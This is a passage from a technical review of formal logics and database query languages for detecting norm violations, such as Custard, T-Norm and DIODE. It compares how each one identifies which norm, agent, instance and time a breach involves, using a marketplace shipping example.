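The claim of impossibility is wrong. In the same year, the same three researchers and two others gave names to implications of this kind in *Norm Modifications in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Palmirani and colleagues, 2005). The paper gives each rule a unique label, which other rules can use in place of the rule itself. The label is a function of time, so N1 could return the 48-hour rule at hour 30 and the 36-hour rule at hour 50. Another rule can annul or amend N1 by mentioning its label.

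The norms in the 2018 paper are implications too. The body of each rule describes the situation and the head states the duty, and a program still derives the duty from the situation. Akinkunmi and Babalola added a place for the identifier in the head. One could change the defeasible rule in the same way by writing its conclusion as Obl(supply(*o*), N1).

A better version of their complaint is that the 2005 logic labels the rule but not the conclusion a program derives from it, which is only "the seller is obliged to supply order 17 at time *t*". Suppose the seller has also signed a premium contract, P1, that requires shipment within 48 hours. Both rules lead to the same obligation, so if the seller ships late, the failed obligation alone doesn't show whether the seller broke N1, P1 or both. Someone would have to go back through the proof to find out. In the 2018 notation, there are two instances,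 one ending in N1 and the other in P1, and two violations.

A label had already made it into a conclusion by 2007. Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, encode a rule very like N1, that customers must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. They use a group of three rules:

- Receiving the invoice at *t* creates an obligation to pay, which would otherwise last indefinitely.
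- Payment ends the obligation one day later.
- If the obligation still exists at *t* + 31, then viol(inv) holds at *t* + 31.

The term viol(inv) contains the name of the group, and another rule can use it to impose a fine, much as N3 depends on N1. But the term doesn't identify the customer or the invoice. The atoms of this logic have no internal structure, so if two invoices were open, a designer would need separate atoms and rules for each. Otherwise, a single payment would settle both.

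*Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Artikis and Sergot, 2010) uses the Event Calculus, a logic for working out which facts hold after a series of events. Its example is NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods. If a consumer accepts a quote that it can't afford, the program sets violation(consumer, *C*) to true. A consumer that later fails to pay by the deadline normally loses the power to accept quotes for ten time units, but if this flag is set, it loses the role of consumer. In the paper's sample run, an agent accepts a quote of 23 for a book without having the funds, sends only 13, and loses the role when the deadline passes.

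The flag identifies the agent and its role but not the norm. This causes no trouble in the example because only one of the printed rules sets the flag. If a second rule set it too, consumers could lose their role because of an unrelated offence. Artikis and Sergot mention that their terms also don't identify which purchase is at issue when a consumer has several open at once. They say that adding a transaction identifier would easily fix this, and a norm identifier could be added in the same way.

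| Form of the conclusion | Norm | Agent | Instance | Time of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| viol(*r*) at *t* | yes | no | no | yes |
| violation(*Role*, *Ag*) | no | yes | no | yes |
| Violate(*a*, *n*, *s*) | yes | yes | yes | no |

The 2018 notation also lets a program quantify over identifiers, a second advantage that Akinkunmi and Babalola mention only briefly. Two violation axioms therefore cover every norm in the rulebook. In the 2007 approach, the designer writes a violation rule for each norm and types that norm's name into it, and a copying mistake would make the monitor report the wrong norm.

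Defeasible logic handles exceptions better because it lets one rule override another, so a permission can defeat a prohibition. The 2018 violation axioms don't refer to permissions. If a seller is banned from using buyers' personal data but permitted to use it for refunds, and uses it for a refund, the program will derive both a violation of the ban and conformance with the permission. The designer has to write each exception into the conditions of the prohibition, as the student registration rule does for suspended students, and this becomes awkward as exceptions accumulate.

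### Reporting a breach before the deadline

Suppose the marketplace runs the program at hour 30. The buyer of order 17 has paid, and the seller has not yet shipped but has 18 hours left to do so. N1 is valid, the instance exists, and the log contains no shipment. All the conditions of the obligation axiom hold, so the program reports that the seller has broken N1.

The error comes from the phrase "there is no action". The axiom is correct if the phrase covers everything that will ever happen. But logic programs usually treat a statement as false when they can't prove it, a convention called negation as failure. At hour 30, the program therefore treats the lack of a shipping record as proof of no shipping, and the axiom doesn't check whether the deadline has passed.

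The program would report a breach of N1 on every order when the buyer pays and withdraw the report only when the parcel leaves. For order 18, the report would last from hour 10 to hour 20. Waiting until the log ends at hour 72 isn't enough, because an order paid for at hour 60 would still appear as a violation. Premature reports also undermine the purpose of naming the norm, because a seller told that it has broken N1 on every new order will ignore reports about N1.

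Prohibitions have a milder version of this problem. Once the seller has shipped to an unverified address, later events can't undo the breach, so only a finding of conformance to N2 can be premature. At hour 15, the program would conclude that the seller has conformed to N2 on order 18, five hours before the seller breaks it.

Both approaches that Akinkunmi and Babalola criticise avoid the error for obligations. Governatori and colleagues derive viol(inv) only if the obligation still exists when the deadline arrives. Artikis and Sergot add a *timeout* event to the log, and the program imposes a sanction only if the obligation still holds when that event occurs.

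To fix this, the obligation axiom needs a current time and a further condition that no action from now on could satisfy the constraint. A program can use the constraint to work out the last time an action could satisfy it, which is the cut-off. For le(E, tdisp(E, 48)), the cut-off is 48 hours after the end of the situation. Two constraints joined by *and* have the earlier of their cut-offs, and two joined by *or* have the later. If a constraint has no upper limit, the agent can still comply at any time, so the program never reports a breach. With this condition, the program first reports the breach on order 17 at hour 48, once the log for that hour is complete.

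Some norms limit when an action begins instead of when it ends. The sweeping robot has to start within four time units of the snow stopping, but it may take all morning to finish. If the log records the sweeping only when it is complete, the program will report a violation while the robot is still sweeping, even though it started on time. To check such norms, the log must also record when actions begin.

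### Does a violation belong to a situation or a time?

The missing check was available in earlier work by Stratulat and colleagues, who proposed in 2001 that an agent violates an obligation if the period for the act is over and the agent has not acted. Akinkunmi and Babalola reject this rule because they think a violation is best understood as occurring in particular circumstances, not at a particular time. They compare two reports about a late teacher. One says that Mr X violated the promptness obligation for the CSC777 class of 1 April 2016. The other says that he violated an obligation to report at the lecture theatre between 10 and 10:10 that day.

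The first report is more useful because it identifies both the rule and the class. Situations can also distinguish cases that clock times can't. If two buyers pay at the same hour, their orders have the same deadline, and only the situation shows which buyer is waiting.

But the second report is worse because it omits the norm's name and the class, not because it includes the hours, so the comparison isn't a fair test of clock times. A report could say that Mr X broke OB101 for the CSC777 class at 10:10. Including the time takes no extra effort, since a program can calculate it from the situation and the constraint. Omitting it makes it harder to put violations in order, to check whether the norm was in force when the agent broke it, and to tell when the time limit for a refund begins.

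N3 shows the difficulty because its refund is due 24 hours after the missed deadline, but Violate(seller, N1, *s*<sub>17</sub>) doesn't include the time of that deadline. A designer can avoid this by setting the refund deadline at 72 hours after the payment, which adds N3's 24 hours to N1's 48. If the marketplace later shortens N1 to 36 hours, someone has to remember to change the 72 to 60.

In *A Norm Enforcement Mechanism for a Time-Constrained Conditional Normative Framework* (2021), Akinkunmi and Babalola summarise their 2020 journal article of the same title and restate the notation as part of an enforcement procedure. A norm rule now has five parts: a normative fluent, a time constraint, a property of situations, a role, and an identifier. An agent acquires an instance of the norm when it plays the role in a situation with the property. Akinkunmi and Babalola still distinguish violations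 by the situation that brought the norm into force, but they now treat each violation as an action with a time.

For an obligation, that time is the longest interval that satisfies the constraint, so the breach of N1 on order 17 occupies hours 0 to 48. For a prohibition, it is the time of the forbidden act, so two parcels sent to an unverified address at different hours now count as two violations. The new definition gives a report all four items in the table above and makes N3 easy to write. The situation for N3 is the violation of N1, and the refund must come within 24 hours after that situation ends, so the refund for order 17 is due by hour 72. If the marketplace shortens N1 to 36 hours, the refund deadline also moves 12 hours earlier.

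The restatement only partly fixes the premature report. Its definition applies to an agent that "has failed" to act within the interval, which suggests that the interval is over, but no explicit condition requires this. The only inference rule in the 2021 paper is for conformance with an obligation. Akinkunmi and Babalola say that they implemented the system, but they report no experiment showing how it behaves before a deadline. A programmer who translated the definition using negation as failure would get the same false report at hour 30, and a duty to refund a delivery fee for an order that isn't late.

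Adding "and the interval has ended" would fix this for N1 but not for every norm. The constraint on the sweeping robot limits only when the action starts, so the longest interval that satisfies it has no end. A monitor that waited for that interval to end would never report the robot, even if the robot never swept. For such norms, the program has to use the last moment at which the agent could still start the action.

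## Finding the violated instances in an event log

Once N1 has a name and a correct cut-off, the marketplace needs a program that lists the orders on which the seller broke N1. Marketplaces usually keep their events in a database, so the obvious program is a database query. Chopra and Singh (2016) describe Custard, a language in which a designer writes each norm in a few lines. A compiler then produces one query for each stage of the norm, and the query for the "violated" stage returns every violated instance.

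### Event tables and the stages of a norm

Custard needs a table for each type of event. Every table has a column for the time and a key, which is a column whose value differs in every row. The marketplace could use four tables:

```
Ordered(buyer, seller, orderID)             key orderID    time t
Acknowledged(seller, orderID)               key orderID    time t
Shipped(seller, parcelID, orderID, check)   key parcelID   time t
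Refunded(seller, refundID, orderID)         key refundID   time t
```

*Shipped* has the parcel number as its key because an order may need several parcels. It also contains the order number, which is called a "foreign key" because it is the key of another table. Custard uses foreign keys to match parcels to orders. In some of the earlier notations, an old act could discharge a new duty. Foreign keys prevent this because a parcel for order 17 can't discharge the duty to ship order 18, whenever it was shipped.

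Custard's word for a norm rule is a norm schema. The three norms look like this:

```
commitment N1 seller to buyer
  create Ordered
  detach Acknowledged[ , Ordered + 240]
  discharge Shipped[ , Acknowledged + 48]

prohibition N2 seller by marketplace
  create Ordered
  violate Shipped where check = "unverified"

commitment N3 seller to buyer
  create Ordered
  detach violated N1
  discharge Refunded[ , violated N1 + 24]
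```

A commitment is a duty that one party owes another. The square brackets give the period in which an event must occur, and a missing left end means that there is no earliest time. The ten-day limit on payment in N1 is an addition that allows unpaid orders to expire. An instance of N1 can reach five stages:

- *created*, when the buyer places an order;
- *detached*, when the marketplace also acknowledges payment, so that the seller now owes the shipment;
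- *expired*, when ten days pass without payment;
- *discharged*, when the seller ships in time;
- *violated*, when the seller owes the shipment and the time for it runs out.

Write *c*, *r* and *u* for the events in the three clauses. *X* ⊓ *Y* means that both *X* and *Y* have occurred, and its time is the later of the two. *X* ⊖ *Y* means that *X* has occurred and the corresponding *Y* has failed to occur. The two definitions of violation are then:

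```
violated commitment(c, r, u)  = (c ⊓ r) ⊖ u
violated prohibition(c, r, u) = c ⊓ r ⊓ u
```

An agent violates a commitment if the create and detach events occur but the discharge event does not occur in time. It violates a prohibition if the create, detach and forbidden events all occur. A norm with no detach clause, such as N2, applies as soon as it is created.

### The shipping log as a set of queries

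Assume that each buyer places the order in the hour of payment. The query for violations of N1 then works as follows:

1. It joins *Ordered* and *Acknowledged* on the order number, which gives order 17 at hour 0 and order 18 at hour 10.
2. For each order, it looks for a parcel with the same order number before the deadline. It finds one for order 18, at hour 20, and drops that order. The parcel for order 17 left at hour 60, which is after hour 48, so order 17 stays.
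3. It gives order 17 the later of two times, hour 0 for the payment and hour 48 for the failure to ship.
4. It returns the row only if that time is in the past.

The last step prevents the premature report that the earlier notation produced at hour 30. The other norms work in the same way, and the results are:

| Norm | Order | Created | Detached | Discharged | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
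| N1 | 17 | hour 0 | hour 0 | – | hour 48 |
| N1 | 18 | hour 10 | hour 10 | hour 20 | – |
| N2 | 17 | hour 0 | hour 0 | – | – |
| N2 | 18 | hour 10 | hour 10 | – | hour 20 |
| N3 | 17 | hour 0 | hour 48 | – | hour 72 |
| N3 | 18 | hour 10 | – | – | – |

These are the three correct violations. Custard has six instances rather than five because it creates N3 for order 18 when the buyer orders, but that instance is never detached, so the seller never owes the refund. N2 on order 17 is never discharged, because the seller could still send a parcel to an unverified address later. Custard's periods exclude their end point, so a parcel that left at exactly hour 48 would be late in Custard but on time under the notation of Akinkunmi and Babalola.

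The N1 query returns a list of orders without the name N1, so a monitor that runs all the queries has to add the right label to each row. Chopra and Singh (2015), in *Cupid*, their earlier language for commitments alone, argue against giving commitments identifiers. A commitment to ship and a commitment to send a tracking number should together amount to a commitment to do both, but if all three have different identifiers, they look unrelated. Chopra and Singh instead identify instances by the keys in the data. This is a good argument against inventing a serial number for each instance, since "order 17" already identifies it. It has little force against the label N1, because a program that compares the content of two norms can ignore their labels.

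Keys can identify instances only if the tables include the right foreign keys. Suppose a payments table has no order number. Under Chopra and Singh's definitions, Cupid matches rows on every column that two tables share, and the payments and orders tables would still share the customer and the merchant, so one payment would count for every order that customer had placed with that merchant. This is worse than the result Chopra and Singh describe for this example, which is that the merchant's commitment could never be detached because nothing would link a payment to an order. If *Shipped* had no order numbers, a single parcel could similarly discharge N1 on all the seller's orders with later deadlines.

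No query can make up for the missing column. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) makes the general point that if two states look identical in the accessible records but require different judgments, no deterministic function of those records can judge both correctly. One parcel that might be for order 17 or order 18 is such a case.

### Authorizations and powers

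Custard also has authorizations and powers, which by convention nobody can violate. Chopra and Singh give the example of an online health vault, where patients store their medical records and can let third parties, such as a health coach, read them. The vault authorizes the coach by sending credentials, and the coach can then expect access between one and ten days after asking for it. The coach can't violate this authorization because it is the coach's privilege. The vault could violate it by blocking the coach, but Chopra and Singh assume that access-control software prevents this. They therefore define the set of violated authorizations as empty.

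A power is the ability to change other agents' norms by declaring the change. For example, the patient can grant or withdraw consent by filling in a form. Under the right conditions, filling in the form is enough to exercise the power, so the power itself can't be violated. If the vault ignores the form, it violates a separate commitment to act on the patient's consent.

The convention is convincing for powers but riskier for authorizations, because it depends on the software working. If a fault locks the coach out for two weeks, the query for violated authorizations still returns nothing, and an auditor might take this as evidence that the coach had the promised access. A designer who wants to detect such failures should write the promise of access as a commitment from the vault to the coach.

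### Do violations stay found?

A buyer who has received a refund because of a violation report needs to know that the report won't disappear the next day. Chopra and Singh prove that new events can add findings but never remove them, a property they call stability. Formally, if a log *M* contains every event in a log *L*, then *X*<sub>*L*</sub> ⊆ *X*<sub>*M*</sub>, where *X*<sub>*L*</sub> is the set of rows that an expression *X* returns on *L*.

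The ⊖ operator is the main threat to stability, because "there is no shipment" can be true at hour 30 and false at hour 40. Custard guards against this by assigning a time to each non-occurrence, such as hour 48 for order 17.

However, the theorem is false as printed. Let *L* be the log at hour 30. The expression for violations of N1 returns order 17 with the time 48, because *L* contains no shipment. If we add a shipment at hour 40 to get *M*, the row disappears. The theorem needs two more conditions: the query must ignore rows whose time is still in the future, and every event added later must have a later time. The compiler meets the first condition by adding `t < NOW()` to each query. The second depends on the log, and a shipping record that arrives a day late would break it.

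Confirming that an event hasn't occurred can also require waiting forever. In Chopra and Singh's first example, the vault commits to authorize a third party within a day if the patient allows it and hasn't revoked the permission. They write this condition as "Allowed except Revoked", with no time limit on the revocation. Since the patient could always revoke the permission later, the time of non-revocation is infinity. The commitment is therefore never detached at any finite time, and the query can never report the vault for ignoring a patient. Checking only whether the patient revoked the permission within a day would fix this. Cupid's test for detach clauses that contain a period with no upper bound would catch the problem.

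Some monitors do withdraw violations. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (Akaichi, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) adds deadlines to GUCON, a framework for policies on how people may use data. Under the paper's formal definition, an agent is in violation if the deadline has passed and the agent has still not acted. The seller would therefore be in violation of N1 on order 17 from hour 48 until the parcel left at hour 60, when the violation would vanish. However, the paper's algorithm also treats a late act as a violation. None of the ten test cases includes a late act, so the tests could not reveal this difference. The algorithm's rule is better for the marketplace, because the buyer's refund shouldn't depend on whether someone ran the query before the parcel left.

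Custard's other theorem concerns safety, which in database theory means that a query on a finite database returns a finite answer. A query for "everything that was not shipped" would be unsafe, because it would have to list every possible order number that wasn't shipped. Custard doesn't allow such a query, because its operator ⊖ always requires a left operand. The designer can only ask which *paid orders* the seller failed to ship, and the answer can't be longer than the list of paid orders.

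### What supports Custard

Chopra and Singh support Custard with these theorems, sketches of their proofs, and a Java compiler that produces queries in SQL, the standard database language. They report no field trial or speed measurements. They argue that the compiler is useful because the queries are too complex to write by hand, and they print a query of several dozen lines for a four-line authorization. That query joins three tables and compares some dates, so a competent programmer could write a much shorter version. The argument is stronger for norms like N3, whose query must contain the whole query for N1.

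The printed query also contains a mistake. The specification requires access to come at least one day after the request, but the query adds zero days, so access an hour after the request would count. The error may be in the compiler or in the printed example, but a test on a few rows of data would have revealed it.

Akaichi and colleagues measured their monitor's speed on synthetic hospital records based on 100 patients. Its running time grew linearly as they increased the number of rules from 5 to 21, and also as they increased the data from 100,000 to a million statements. These results are encouraging for a marketplace with many orders, but they don't show whether the monitor's verdicts are right.

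### Counting violations of one norm

Suppose the health coach obtains a patient's record once and forwards it to two other companies. The vault prohibits forwarding, and Custard creates one instance of this prohibition for each access to a record, so only one instance is violated. The query returns two rows, one for each violation, because the definition of a violated prohibition joins the instance to each forbidden event, and each forwarding has its own key.

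In another of Chopra and Singh's norms, the vault commits to declare a third party "out of compliance" if that party breaks the prohibition more than twice in a year. They count the rows, using the key of the forwarding to identify each violation. This seems right for privacy, since the patient loses more privacy with each new recipient. If the vault counted accesses instead, a coach could send one record to fifty companies and have only one violation counted.

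Matching shared columns causes a problem here too. The tables of accesses and forwardings both have a column for the content of the record, so the query finds a violation only if the coach forwards exactly what it received. If the coach deletes one line before forwarding the record, the query misses the violation. A designer can avoid this by giving the two columns different names.

Custard timestamps a yearly count at the end of the year, so even if the coach forwards three records in the first week, the vault doesn't have to act until the year is over. Chopra and Singh designed it this way for stability, because a later negative amount can bring a sum back below its limit. But additional violations can't reduce a count, so a monitor could safely report "more than two" at the third forwarding. It would have to wait until the end of the year only for conditions such as "fewer than three".

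An agent may make several attempts to fulfil a commitment, which creates a different difficulty. Under the merged norm M, which combines N1 and N2, the seller can make up for a parcel to an unverified address by sending a second one to a verified address in time. In Custard, the designer would write the discharge clause as *Shipped* with the condition that the address is verified. Under the definition of ⊖ for such clauses, an instance is violated as soon as any parcel fails the condition, which for order 18 happens at hour 20. A second parcel sent to a verified address in time would then discharge the same instance, so order 18 would appear in both the violated list and the discharged list. The definition works if there is at most one parcel per order. Otherwise, the designer should put parcels to verified addresses in a separate table.

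The choice of key can also increase the number of violations of a commitment. *Acknowledged* has the order number as its key, so each order can have only one acknowledgement. If the key were a payment number, a buyer who paid twice by mistake would create two detached instances of N1. If the seller then sent nothing, the query would return two violations for one missing parcel.

Law has the same problem and leaves some of it to judgment. The US rule for health-privacy penalties, eCFR's *§ 160.406 Violations of an identical requirement or prohibition*, bases the number of violations on the nature of the obligation, such as whether it requires an act within a certain time or concerns certain persons. If a violation continues, each day counts as a separate violation. Custard's definitions produce one violation for a missed deadline, however long the delay. A marketplace that wanted to charge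 for each day of delay could count the days between the violation and the late shipment, without changing N1.

### One alarm, several deadlines

It can also be unclear how to count repeated triggers. Suppose a norm says that when the alarm rings, everyone must leave the building within ten minutes, and the alarm is still ringing after two minutes. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, observe that nobody would think they now have two more minutes to get out. But if a loudspeaker announcement says that everyone must leave within ten minutes, and it is repeated two minutes later, the deadline arguably does move, which they call deadline shifting.

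They write a norm as (*c*, φ, *ttf*), where *c* is the trigger, φ is what the agent must achieve and *ttf* is the time allowed. To distinguish the two cases, they add two relations between norms. If one norm *blocks* another, then the second can't create a duty while a duty from the first is active. If one norm *cancels* another, then it removes the other's existing duty when it applies. A norm can also block or cancel itself. The alarm norm blocks itself, so the first deadline stands, whereas the announcement norm cancels itself, so the latest deadline replaces the earlier one. If neither relation holds, the duties accumulate. For triggers at minutes 0 and 2, the results are:

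| Relation | Deadlines | Person leaves at minute 11 | Person never leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| norm blocks itself | minute 10 | one violation | one violation |
| norm cancels itself | minute 12 | no violation | one violation |
| neither | minutes 10 and 12 | one violation | two violations |

The problem in the last row gets worse if a monitor checks the alarm every second, because each check creates another duty. One solution is to make the trigger an event, the alarm *starting* to ring, instead of a state. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk use states because states are more general, and this choice is why they need blocking.

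In the marketplace, the key of *Acknowledged* has the same effect as blocking. If a fault causes the marketplace to acknowledge the payment for order 17 again at hour 20, the database rejects the second row for that order, and the deadline stays at hour 48. But giving the seller another 48 hours when the buyer changes the order at hour 20 requires cancelling instead of blocking. To do this in Custard, the designer would have to record the change as a new type of event and write a clause for it.

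Cancelling lets an agent postpone a deadline forever if someone keeps renewing the trigger. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk rule this out by requiring every chain of deadline shifts to be finite. With this requirement, they prove that an agent who never fulfils a duty eventually violates it, as long as norms only cancel themselves. But a monitor can't check the requirement at runtime, because another shift could always follow. A marketplace should set a maximum number of extensions instead.

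Their framework also needs something like keys. They mention an agent who receives two fines of 50 euros, the second before paying the first. The framework can store both deadlines, but it ends every duty to achieve φ once φ is true. If φ is "pay 50 euros", one payment clears both fines. To keep them separate, the designer has to include the number of the fine in φ.

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk distinguish the end of a duty from the end of a violation. Some duties, such as delivering a wedding cake, end at the deadline, while others, such as paying a debt, continue after it. In both cases, the violation remains on record in every later state. The duty in N1 also continues, since the seller still owes order 17 after hour 48.

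### T-Norm and the instances it stores

Custard calculates the state of an instance when someone runs a query. T-Norm, which Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, propose, instead creates a record for each instance and updates it as events arrive. They call this record a deontic relation. In simplified form, N1 would be:

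```
NORM N1
ON acknowledgement of payment for an order
THEN compute the deadline, 48 hours later
     create a deontic relation dr from N1, with the seller as debtor
     ON shipment of that order BEFORE the deadline
     THEN record that the seller fulfils dr
     ELSE record that the seller violates dr
```

For a prohibition, the designer swaps the last two outcomes, so performing the act is the violation. T-Norm therefore has no separate types for obligations and prohibitions. Each norm becomes three "if conditions, then actions" rules: the first creates the relation, the second responds to the act and the third responds to the deadline. The third rule applies only when the deadline arrives, so it can't produce a premature report.

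For order 17, the monitor would store four facts: N1 generated the relation, the acknowledgement at hour 0 activated it, the seller violated it, and the deadline at hour 48 was the violating event. Together, these facts identify the norm, the instance, the agent and the time. Treating the deadline as an event also gives the monitor something to record at hour 48, when it would otherwise have nothing to report.

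T-Norm handles exceptions better than the notation of Akinkunmi and Babalola. For example, drivers who enter Milan's restricted traffic zone have to pay a fee, but ambulance drivers don't. In T-Norm, the designer writes the exemption as a separate rule that refers to the norm by name and runs before it. The text of the norm stays the same, which matters if agents are already planning around it.

Small details in a norm can affect whom the monitor reports. In the 2021 version of the Milan norm, the vehicle's owner owes the fee but anyone may pay it. The version in Roshankish and Fornara's later guide to writing norms in T-Norm, *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, requires the owner to pay. If a passenger paid, the monitor would record that the owner complied under the first version but violated the norm under the second.

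Fornara and colleagues tested T-Norm with a Java prototype, after translating the norms into rules by hand. They report no measurements of speed or accuracy. They also assume, as Custard's stability theorem does, that nobody adds past events to the log.

Systems of language model agents have begun to store commitments in a similar way. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), agents delegate tasks to one another through records that contain an identifier, a version number, the two agents, the agreed outcome and its terms, and a status. The delegating agent updates the status after checking the evidence. If the status becomes "violated", it closes the commitment and may give the task to another agent. The delegating agent therefore judges whether a promise made to it was kept, whereas anyone with access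 to Custard's tables can rerun the query.

A T-Norm relation can also cover many agents. For example, Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release. T-Norm creates one relation for each new DVD, not one for each combination of DVD and library, so every library that lends the DVD too early violates the same relation. As with the forwarded record, one instance can have several violations, and the monitor distinguishes them by the agent and the loan.

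This works for prohibitions, because each loan has a lender. It is less reliable for obligations, such as a rule that students must return to their classrooms within five minutes of the bell. Roshankish and Fornara expect the relation to produce a violation for each student who stays out. But the rule for missed deadlines applies only if nobody has fulfilled the relation yet, so if one student returned on time, the others' violations would go unreported. If no student returned, the rule still could not identify the violators, because T-Norm determines who is involved from the act of returning, which never happened.

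Roshankish and Fornara suggest rewriting the norm as a prohibition on being in the courtyard more than five minutes after the bell, because the monitor then has fewer results to compute. The prohibition also links each violation to an offender, but it misses a student who has left the school. The alternative is to create a separate relation for each student on the register, which requires the monitor to have a list of the students in advance.

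## Choosing among several norms that could explain a breach

A complete log shows which norm the seller broke, but evidence is often less specific. Suppose the marketplace upholds a complaint about order 23 under the heading "shipping fault", which covers both late parcels and parcels sent to unverified addresses. The shipping record is missing. The seller has broken N1, N2 or both. Custard's query for N1 would treat the missing record as a missing parcel and report a late shipment, which may be wrong. The monitor has to reason backwards from the complaint to the norms whose breach would explain it.

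### A violation constant for each norm

Anderson's single constant *Viol* is no help here, because the complaint already implies that it is true. DIODE, a framework that Leendert van der Torre developed with Yao-Hua Tan, gives each norm its own violation constant. The basic idea is to turn "if *a*, then *b* is obligatory" into a statement about the facts:

```
a ∧ ¬V_i → b
```

In words, if *a* holds and nobody has violated norm *i*, then *b* holds. For N1, if the buyer paid and V1 is false, the seller shipped in time. This version allows V1 to be true even when the seller complied. Van der Torre (1997), in *Reasoning about Obligations*, therefore uses a stronger version, which is equivalent to:

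```
V_i ↔ a ∧ ¬b
```

For order 23, V1 is true exactly when the buyer paid and the parcel left late, and V2 is true exactly when the parcel went to an unverified address. The seller can break N1 on one order and comply with it on another, so the marketplace needs a separate set of constants for each order.

Separate constants also prevent some false reports. In an office example that van der Torre takes from Ramos and Fiadeiro, one rule requires Ann or John to prepare the budget, and a second forbids Ann to do it. A manager gives the job to Ann. In standard deontic logic, the two rules together imply a duty to give it to John, so a program that reports every unfulfilled obligation reports an extra violation. DIODE has constants only for the written rules, so it reports only the breach of the second rule.

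### Diagnosis by minimal sets

DIODE borrows its method from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory for finding faults in machines. In Reiter's theory, a diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that assuming they are broken and all others work is consistent with what the machine did. A set is minimal if no smaller set contained in it also meets this condition. One of his examples, a circuit with five logic gates and the wrong output, has three diagnoses, one with a single gate and two with a pair of gates each. The pairs count as minimal because neither contains the gate in the single-gate diagnosis.

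DIODE replaces components with norms. The program assumes that the seller broke a certain set of norms and no others, then checks whether this fits the facts. For N1 and N2 on order 23, there are four possibilities:

| Assumed violations | Fits the complaint? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | – |
| {V1} | yes | yes |
| {V2} | yes | yes |
| {V1, V2} | yes | no |

The minimal diagnoses are {V1} and {V2}. Van der Torre calls minimal diagnoses "benevolent" because they rest on a presumption of innocence, and calls the largest consistent sets "exigent". Here the exigent diagnosis is {V1, V2}.

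Once N3 is included, comparing diagnoses by set inclusion gives a different result from counting violations. Suppose the refund records are complete and show that the seller never refunded the delivery fee. If the parcel was late, the seller also broke N3, so the minimal diagnoses become {V1, V3} and {V2}. A program that selected the diagnosis with the fewest violations would choose {V2}, and the seller would avoid a finding of lateness because it had also failed to pay the refund that lateness requires. Reiter's definition uses set inclusion, so it keeps both diagnoses.

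### When the smallest explanation is wrong

Suppose the parcel for order 23 actually left at hour 60 and went to an unverified address. The seller broke both N1 and N2, but neither minimal diagnosis contains both. If the monitor picks {V2}, the seller will check addresses more carefully but continue to ship late.

More evidence can make this worse. If the courier confirms that the address was unverified, {V2} becomes the only minimal diagnosis, because this is enough to explain the complaint. The monitor would then rule out a breach of N1, although nobody has shown that the parcel left on time.

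Preferring small explanations is reasonable when breaches are rare and unrelated. If a seller breaks each of two norms on 10% of orders, independently, it breaks at least one on 19% of orders and both on 1%, so about one faulty order in nineteen involves both breaches. But a seller in a hurry may ship late and skip the address check. If each breach still occurs on 10% of orders but half of the late parcels go to unverified addresses, the seller breaks both norms on 5% of orders and at least one on 15%, so a third of the faulty orders involve both.

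It is safer to report which violations appear in every diagnosis that fits the facts, minimal or not, and which appear in only some. After the complaint, breaches of N1 and N2 are both possible, but neither is certain. The courier's evidence makes the breach of N2 certain, while a breach of N1 is still only possible. The refund depends on N1, so the monitor can't yet determine whether the seller owes it.

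Sometimes every explanation leads to the same penalty. Robaldo and Sun (2017), in *Reified Input/Output logic*, imagine that John has either killed a dog or robbed a bank, that nobody can tell which, and that each offence carries two years in prison. Reasoning by cases, one would conclude that John should get two years. They reject this conclusion because they think the penalty should apply only if there is concrete evidence of what John did. This is convincing for punishment, since John can't defend himself properly without knowing the charge, but less so for compensation, because a buyer may have suffered the same loss whichever norm the seller broke.

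The opposite presumption can also be useful. Ramos and Fiadeiro wanted to check plans for office procedures before anyone followed them. If a plan doesn't specify that an invoice goes straight to the person who checks it, somebody may later send it elsewhere, so an exigent diagnosis reports the gap as a violation. A marketplace auditor could use an exigent diagnosis to find orders with no record of whether the address was verified.

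However, an exigent diagnosis can also include norms that may not apply. If nobody knows whether the buyer has paid, it is consistent to assume that the buyer paid and the seller shipped late, so V1 appears in the diagnosis. Van der Torre fixes this by adding a constant for whether each norm applies and considering violations only of norms that the facts show to apply.

### Exceptions, conflicts and contrary-to-duty norms

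A diagnosis can be no better than the definitions of its violation constants, and those definitions depend on how the norms interact. An agent that fails to do what it normally should may have violated a norm or may fall under an exception. The seller's failure to follow the text of N1 or N2 could fit any of three patterns.

**An exception defeats a norm.** Suppose the marketplace lets sellers ship to its own collection points without verifying the address. A parcel sent to a collection point doesn't violate N2, although it went to an unverified address. The definition of V2 must therefore include the exception:

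```
V2 ↔ unverified ∧ ¬collection_point
```

**Two norms conflict.** Suppose the buyer of order 24 pays at hour 0 and gives a single address, which is still unverified at hour 48. If the seller ships at hour 47, it fulfils N1 and breaks N2. If it waits for verification, it breaks N1 at hour 48. If it ships to the still unverified address at hour 60, it breaks both. It could comply with both only if the marketplace verified the address in time.

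A single violation constant can't represent this situation. Anderson's logic includes an axiom that a state without violations is possible. Van der Torre points out that two conflicting obligations make *Viol* unavoidable, which contradicts the axiom. With separate constants, the program can derive "V1 or V2" without a contradiction, and the seller's choice determines which is true.

The marketplace could resolve the conflict by ranking N2 above N1. N2 would then be an exception to N1, which would not apply while the address was unverified. Waiting would break neither norm, so the monitor would report no violation and the seller would owe no refund.

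Rulebooks don't always rank their norms. Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues (2023), in *Compliance checking on first-order knowledge with conflicting and compensatory norms*, use an example in which a company has a licence to evaluate a product. Article 2 forbids it to publish the results without the licensor's approval, while Article 4 obliges it to publish them if someone has commissioned an independent evaluation. The text doesn't specify which article prevails if the evaluation was commissioned but the licensor hasn't approved publication. Robaldo and colleagues decide that Article 4 does, and acknowledge that this is their own addition. If Article 2 prevailed instead, the same company would be in violation if it published.

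If nobody has ranked the norms, the monitor should report the norm the seller broke and mention the norm it conflicted with. This does not settle whether the conflict excuses the seller.

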